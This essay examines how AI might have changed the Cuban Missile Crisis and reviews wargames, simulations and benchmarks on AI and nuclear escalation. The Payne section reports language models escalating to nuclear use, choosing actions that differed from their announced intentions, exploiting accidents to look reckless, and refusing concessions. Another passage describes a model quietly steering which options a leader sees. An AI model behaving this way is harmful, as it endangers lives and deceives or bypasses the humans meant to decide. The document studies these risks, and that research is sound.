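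A more modest change would have been to leave Savitsky in command and give him software that could tell practice depth charges from real ones by their sound and force. Washington's description of its signals may never have reached the captains, and this software would have made up for that. It would have lowered the risk, whereas a torpedo that chose its own targets would have raised it unless its orders were very restrictive.

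### The U-2 shot down over Cuba

An automated response would have taken away Kennedy's choice not to attack the battery that shot down Anderson's plane. Johnson does not replay this decision, but an experiment on automated threats suggests why a government might want such a system.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that an automated system would carry out the threat. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It made the members of Parliament nine points more likely to support backing down, although on average they found the automated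 threat no more believable than an ordinary one.

If Kennedy had announced automatic attacks on any battery that fired, Khrushchev might have taken the warning more seriously. The survey result suggests this, though it measured attitudes to a nuclear threat and is only a loose guide. The warning would still have made little difference, because Khrushchev had already forbidden his forces to fire and a local commander disobeyed. An automated threat works on a leader who controls the people with the weapons. In this case it would probably not have prevented the shootdown, and the automatic attack would then have killed Soviet soldiers while Khrushchev was offering a deal.

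Automation on the Soviet side could have had the opposite effect. An automated battery programmed to follow Khrushchev's ban would have let Anderson pass. Leys reports that supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to eventually follow rules scrupulously, and in this case obeying the ban would have been safer than acting on initiative. But the benefit depends entirely on the rule, because a battery programmed to protect the missile sites from reconnaissance would have fired on every U-2 within range.

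Kennedy could also have used AI to assess who had ordered the attack. It could have reminded the advisers who blamed the Kremlin that local commanders sometimes act alone, or it could have reinforced their mistake with a precise-looking probability. Neither answer would necessarily have changed Kennedy's decision, since he held back without knowing who was responsible.

Replacing the pilots with AI would have had mixed effects. With no dead pilot, Kennedy would have faced less pressure to retaliate for the plane shot down over Cuba. But if the U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace had been autonomous, Soviet officers might have been slower to accept that it had lost its way. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks warns, in a policy brief collected in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), that adversaries may forgive human errors more readily than machine errors.

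### Khrushchev's two letters

An AI system could have made it easier or harder for Kennedy to reach the deal Khrushchev proposed in his second letter, to trade the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey.

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, who study international relations, argue that AI would have helped. In a brief in Erskine's collection, they summarise thought experiments on the Cuban crisis and on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that alarmed Soviet leaders. Their central idea is "security dilemma sensibility", which leaders show when they accept that an adversary may be acting out of fear and that their own actions may have helped cause that fear. Wheeler and Holmes think AI could encourage this by finding patterns in historical and current data that human analysts overlook.

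Their brief does not discuss the two letters, but the idea applies to them too. A system built for this purpose could have shown that the Jupiters threatened the Soviet Union much as the missiles in Cuba threatened the United States. On that reading, the second letter contained a reasonable grievance, and the trade would have been easier to defend. Kennedy hardly needed persuading, so the system would have helped by winning over his advisers.

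The same letters could also have misled a machine. Software that compared their styles might have concluded within minutes that other Soviet leaders had written the second letter, a mistake historians made for years. If the ExComm had then believed that hardliners had overruled Khrushchev, it would have had more reason to prepare for war. A system with access to American newspapers might have found a better explanation in Walter Lippmann's column.

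Wheeler and Holmes do not want AI to conduct the diplomacy. Scimex reports their view that AI cannot experience fear or trust, and in their brief they warn that relying on it heavily could displace the personal contact through which leaders build trust. Robert Kennedy's conversation with the Soviet ambassador is an example of such contact.

Secrecy is a further problem. Berkoff wanted AI spread throughout the decision-making system so that no faction could use it to gain an advantage. But Kennedy hid his offer to remove the Jupiter missiles from many of his own advisers. Entering the offer into a shared system could have let more people discover it, but without it the system would have predicted Khrushchev's reply from the wrong terms.

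### How the replay fares under Johnson's rules

Johnson's 2022 article adapts its rules for counterfactuals from the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin. Under these rules, an author should specify a cause and an outcome and connect them logically. "AI in 1962" is too vague to be a cause, since a system that reads photographs and a torpedo that selects its own targets would affect events in different ways. Considering one decision and one machine at a time solves much of this problem, but the logical link is often still incomplete. O'Hanlon's replay, for example, needs a reason why Kennedy would have followed the machine's advice when he rejected the same advice from his generals.

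The minimal-rewrite rule is harder to satisfy. Johnson's example of a good rewrite is a 1914 in which nobody assassinates Archduke Franz Ferdinand. He adds that the rule works best when the imagined change was quite likely and the real outcome was less likely. A week of cloud over Cuba meets that standard, but modern AI in 1962 does not because nobody could have built it. The best historical test of Johnson's claim about decision time is therefore a counterfactual without AI.

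Johnson also warns against "surgical counterfactuals", which change one condition and hold everything else constant. A United States with modern AI would also have had the satellites and computer networks that modern AI depends on. It might have spotted the missiles before they reached their sites. Knowing this, Khrushchev might never have tried to install them in secret, and there would have been no crisis. B-59 might have been in touch with Moscow, and the leaders would not have had to communicate by slow telegrams and radio broadcasts.

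Weapons and doctrine would have changed too. Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. According to History News Network, the Soviet Union had 25 intercontinental missiles able to reach the United States in 1962, while the United States had 180 able to reach the Soviet Union. By Horowitz's reasoning, Moscow would have been more tempted to automate. The choice of training data also creates a difficulty, because a present-day language model would already have learned from histories of the crisis how it ended.

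Including all these changes can make the story more consistent, but then it is no longer a minimal rewrite, and nobody can tell how much of the difference AI caused. Scenarios set in the near future largely avoid this problem. Johnson asks that most of their conditions already exist or be expected soon, and AI meets that requirement in a clash over Taiwan.

The last rule, openness to refutation, requires an author to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis. The events of 1962 provide some evidence of this kind. In one of Johnson's scenarios, China holds a nuclear exercise near Taiwan, and the United States uses an AI-enhanced cyber intrusion to find out whether the exercise is genuine. China discovers the intrusion and mistakes it for the start of an attack. Johnson writes that this chain of events would be implausible without the new technology. That is true of this particular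 chain, but the crew that shot down Anderson also treated spying as preparation for an invasion, without any such technology. The Cuban case therefore supports a weaker claim, that AI could make an old kind of misreading faster or more common. Wargames can begin to test this claim.

Johnson answers objections of this sort by saying that counterfactuals are not predictions. He attaches no probabilities to his scenarios, and he judges counterfactuals by whether they change how people think and eventually behave. In his 2023 article, he again recommends them as a way to challenge conventional wisdom and expose bias. The replay has some value by this standard, because it challenges the assumption that human control over nuclear launches is a sufficient safeguard. Kennedy's most important early choice was about a conventional air strike, which such control would not have covered.

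The standard is also lenient, since a scenario can change minds and still be wrong. Johnson observes that people judge an event more probable after reading a vivid and specific account of it, and he wants to use this tendency in counterfactuals to widen planners' imaginations. In his later work on synthetic foresight, he treats it as a danger when a machine writes the scenario. His rules protect readers of human-written scenarios somewhat by requiring the author to set out each step, but they do not show how likely any step is.

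## What wargames and AI simulations show about escalation

Johnson's scenarios depend on leaders who defer to software within minutes and on systems that treat each other's precautions as threats. Researchers have tested parts of these scenarios by putting experienced people in simulated crises that involve AI, and by having language models lead the rival states.

### Officials facing a rival's AI

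In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran two tabletop exercises on AI and deterrence. The introduction to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* asks what the Cuban Missile Crisis would look like "at machine speed", but the games used invented countries. The 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, made decisions for Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. The designers scripted Purple to escalate in each of three rounds, and by the last it was attacking Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases with conventional weapons.

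CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that Purple had some. Their briefings were otherwise identical. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful the responses were. More than 60 per cent of each group combined several instruments, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and nobody relied on military options alone. In later rounds, the groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

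CSIS presents these results as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the games were too narrow to show that. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games tested only the effect of how much players knew about it. The players had no AI advisers of their own and so could not show automation bias. With only 29 people, the games could also have missed a small or moderate effect.

One difference was statistically significant. After Purple's widespread attacks in the third round, players who knew about its AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave a way out. Those who did not know compensated for their ignorance by hitting back harder, though still with conventional weapons. This fits Johnson's worry that an adversary's use of AI will make its intentions harder to read. But CSIS made at least six such comparisons, which raises the odds that one would look significant by chance.

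In their discussions, both groups of players looked for ways to slow the crisis down, and both wanted more surveillance of Purple. They realised that Purple's warning systems might misidentify extra surveillance as preparation to attack, but they judged the information worth the risk. The Soviet crew that shot down Major Anderson had mistaken his surveillance flight for preparation to attack.

### Experts offered an AI adviser

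A workshop at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace came closer to testing how people treat a machine's advice. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe giving technology and regional experts an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room.

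This is very different from Johnson's flash war, in which the White House acts on a machine's advice within five minutes. But slower deliberation does not give leaders more time to decide. If the ExComm had spent two of its six days questioning a computer, it would have had four left for everything else. The workshop also had no comparison group. Its participants were there to discuss AI, which probably made them more inquisitive than exhausted officials would be.

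Chivvis and Kavanagh also see dangers. One participant compared having an AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there, and an analyst might hesitate to contradict either. Elsewhere in the exercise, the experts had intelligence that China had handed its decisions to an AI system. China's intentions became very hard to interpret because the experts could no longer tell whether a person or a machine had chosen a move. Chivvis and Kavanagh also cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which participants were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when the weapon used AI.

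### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used no human players in the games he ran for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He points out that earlier authors, including Johnson, had to theorise about how AI would reason in a nuclear crisis. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself.

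Payne based the two powers loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962. President Alpha is young, Harvard-educated and anxious not to look weak after early setbacks abroad. Premier Beta is an unpredictable party veteran of humble origins. Alpha has more nuclear warheads and Beta has a much larger army. The seven scenarios include a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, a struggle between a rising and a declining power, and a standoff like the one over Berlin, but none concerns Cuba.

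In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored each option for his analysis, but the models were given only verbal descriptions.

Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of the games. Signalling means steps such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration or moving them forward, and it involves no attack. Payne also reports that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use, and commentators usually repeat this second figure. The two are compatible, because the first requires both sides to signal while the second requires only one side to use a weapon. The difference is clearer in the share of games in which each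 model reached each level:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Even the figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high. They appear to count every action that scored at least as high as a limited nuclear strike, including two options that only threaten a strategic attack. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Still, the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than any government has since 1945.

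Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of actions.

Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions, so this looks like an important difference between models and human leaders. The rules of the game explain some of it. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The models could send signals and make public statements, but they had no private channel like the one Robert Kennedy used to offer to withdraw the Jupiter missiles, so they could not have settled the crisis as the two leaders did in 1962.

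Payne suggests that the models may also lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, which is consistent with Blight's account of the crisis. Alternatively, Payne suggests, the human taboo against nuclear use may be weaker than it looks because no crisis has tested it hard enough.

### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. In the nine games without one, it was restrained and lost every time it played another model. The other twelve games ended after a fixed number of turns, and the side with more territory won. In these, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight contests and reached at least the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight. The median of its highest scores rose from 175, the score for moving tactical weapons forward, to 900, which lies between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning.

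Rivals that had learned to predict restraint were unprepared for the change. In one game, Claude was well ahead with two turns left and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

Payne's deadlines did not make the models hurry, so these results do not clearly confirm Johnson's claim about decision time. The models went through the same steps of assessment and prediction every turn. The deadline made a losing position final, and the models escalated to avoid defeat. Kennedy had also set a date for being ready to attack, but he could have let it pass. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario.

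Payne also included accidents in the simulation. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more escalatory one. The program told that model about the accident but showed its rival only the action. Kennedy's advisers were in a similar position to the rival after the attack on Anderson's plane. Some models treated their own accidents as a chance to gain an advantage by looking reckless.

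Accidents also produced two of the three cases of strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and what it called a "strictly limited" campaign of tactical strikes in the other, before the program raised both to all-out war. Only Gemini chose such a war deliberately. Sagan's warning about accidents in complex systems applies here, although Payne's program gave no one the chance to stop an accident that people on the spot often had in 1962.

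### Did the scenarios cause the escalation?

In *Do AIs Use Nukes 95% of the Time?*, the historian Joseph Campo argues that Payne's scenarios baited the models. In one, the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation" and success required decisive nuclear action. In another, defeat meant the overthrow of the government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders. Campo thinks the stakes in 1962 were far lower, and finds it remarkable that the models so rarely chose all-out war.

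He is right about the most extreme scenarios but goes too far when he says that Washington did not risk losing key allies. The ExComm worried about American credibility in NATO, and one of Payne's scenarios centers on a similar fear. In that scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic threats within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 playing against itself went no further than nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

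Payne uses such contrasts to respond to the criticism that Cold War cues determined the results. He reasons that if they had, all three models would have behaved alike. The contrasts show that the wording did not fully determine the models' behavior, but alarming wording could still have made all of them more aggressive.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory offer some evidence that the structure of the game matters. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute and let them set their own aims and make any move they liked. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson also gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. They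 ran each version only a few times. Their experiment also differed from Payne's in letting players make any move instead of choosing from a menu, so they do not know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, based on the texts models learn from. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. Johnson makes a similar argument about generative AI. Both explanations could be true, since a model trained mostly on texts about coercion may use coercion only when the game gives it something to win.

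Another problem with replaying October 1962 using language models is that they may repeat the history in their training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing Kennedy might likewise choose a quarantine because Kennedy did. Researchers would then learn little from its restraint about how it would handle a new crisis.

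### A benchmark with many more questions

Researchers had found signs of escalation before Payne did. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran a wargame among invented nations. Most of the language models escalated, often suddenly, and a few eventually used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were significantly affected by changes to the scenario.

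*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested such effects on a much larger scale. Benjamin Jensen, who also worked on the CSIS games, and his co-authors gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked every version five times, with the answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

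In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. Threats were much more common, and the combined rate for nuclear threats and use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's, which look far more alarming. Payne recorded whether a model ever reached a given level of escalation during a game that could last 40 turns, whereas the benchmark posed single questions and did not include the adversary's response to the model's answer.

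The benchmark supports the objection about wording only in part. Jensen and colleagues added a sentence saying the state's survival was at stake, and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the nuclear rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. The country mattered more, as the rate across all the models was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States in otherwise identical situations. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, so Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias. Language can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

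The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Kennedy would soon have stopped trusting an adviser who favoured a nuclear threat in the morning and diplomacy in the afternoon, but an official who asks a model only once will not notice that it might have answered differently.

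The benchmark has no human answers to compare with the models' answers, and its answer options leave out private signals, conditional offers and requests for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Experts who reviewed the alternatives proposed across the whole benchmark could match most of them to an existing option.

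### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne does not expect governments to let language models launch missiles. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Panda and Reddie reply that games between models provide data about models but little evidence about a nuclear crisis between human leaders.

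Both points are sound, and the difference between them matters for Johnson's argument, because a model's tendency to recommend threats becomes dangerous only if people accept the recommendations. Kennedy rejected much of what his generals advised, and the Carnegie experts were similarly sceptical of their imaginary assistant. But a model could influence a president without persuading him if its output determined which options his staff prepared or which reports they treated as urgent, and he might never learn that a machine had made the selection.

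CSIS argues that an AI system trained on records of past events would rarely predict war, because most military movements do not lead to war. A language model trained on writings about nuclear strategy has learned from a very different sample, so results from one kind of system may not predict how the other would behave.

An experiment that closed this gap would give human players under time pressure advice from a working system, and compare their choices with those of players who had no such advice. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for experimental wargames on decision-support systems in nuclear crises. It mentions Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped move US policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

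### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment of this kind, all except Israel and North Korea. These are political statements, and their wording varies. Johnson's flash war would not have violated them, because human leaders authorised the nuclear exchange.

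The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Governments are finding more uses for AI. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that the United States is modernising its nuclear command and communications, and that AI could improve how early-warning systems process and verify information. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that the necessary safeguards are not yet in place and urges every nuclear-armed state to review its systems with AI in mind.

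The prospects for a treaty are poor. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless describes AI as a promising subject for cooperation, because concern about it has already led to modest progress outside traditional arms control.

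Even without new agreements, AI may not make nuclear war more likely. If Horowitz is right about retaliation, a government confident in its submarines and missiles has little reason to hand decisions to a machine. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks.

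The effect may also change as officials get used to the technology. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that training and prior experience could determine whether AI helps in a crisis, because people who have used a system learn where it fails. But if the system works well in routine exercises for years, officials could also become complacent about using it in a crisis unlike any of those exercises.
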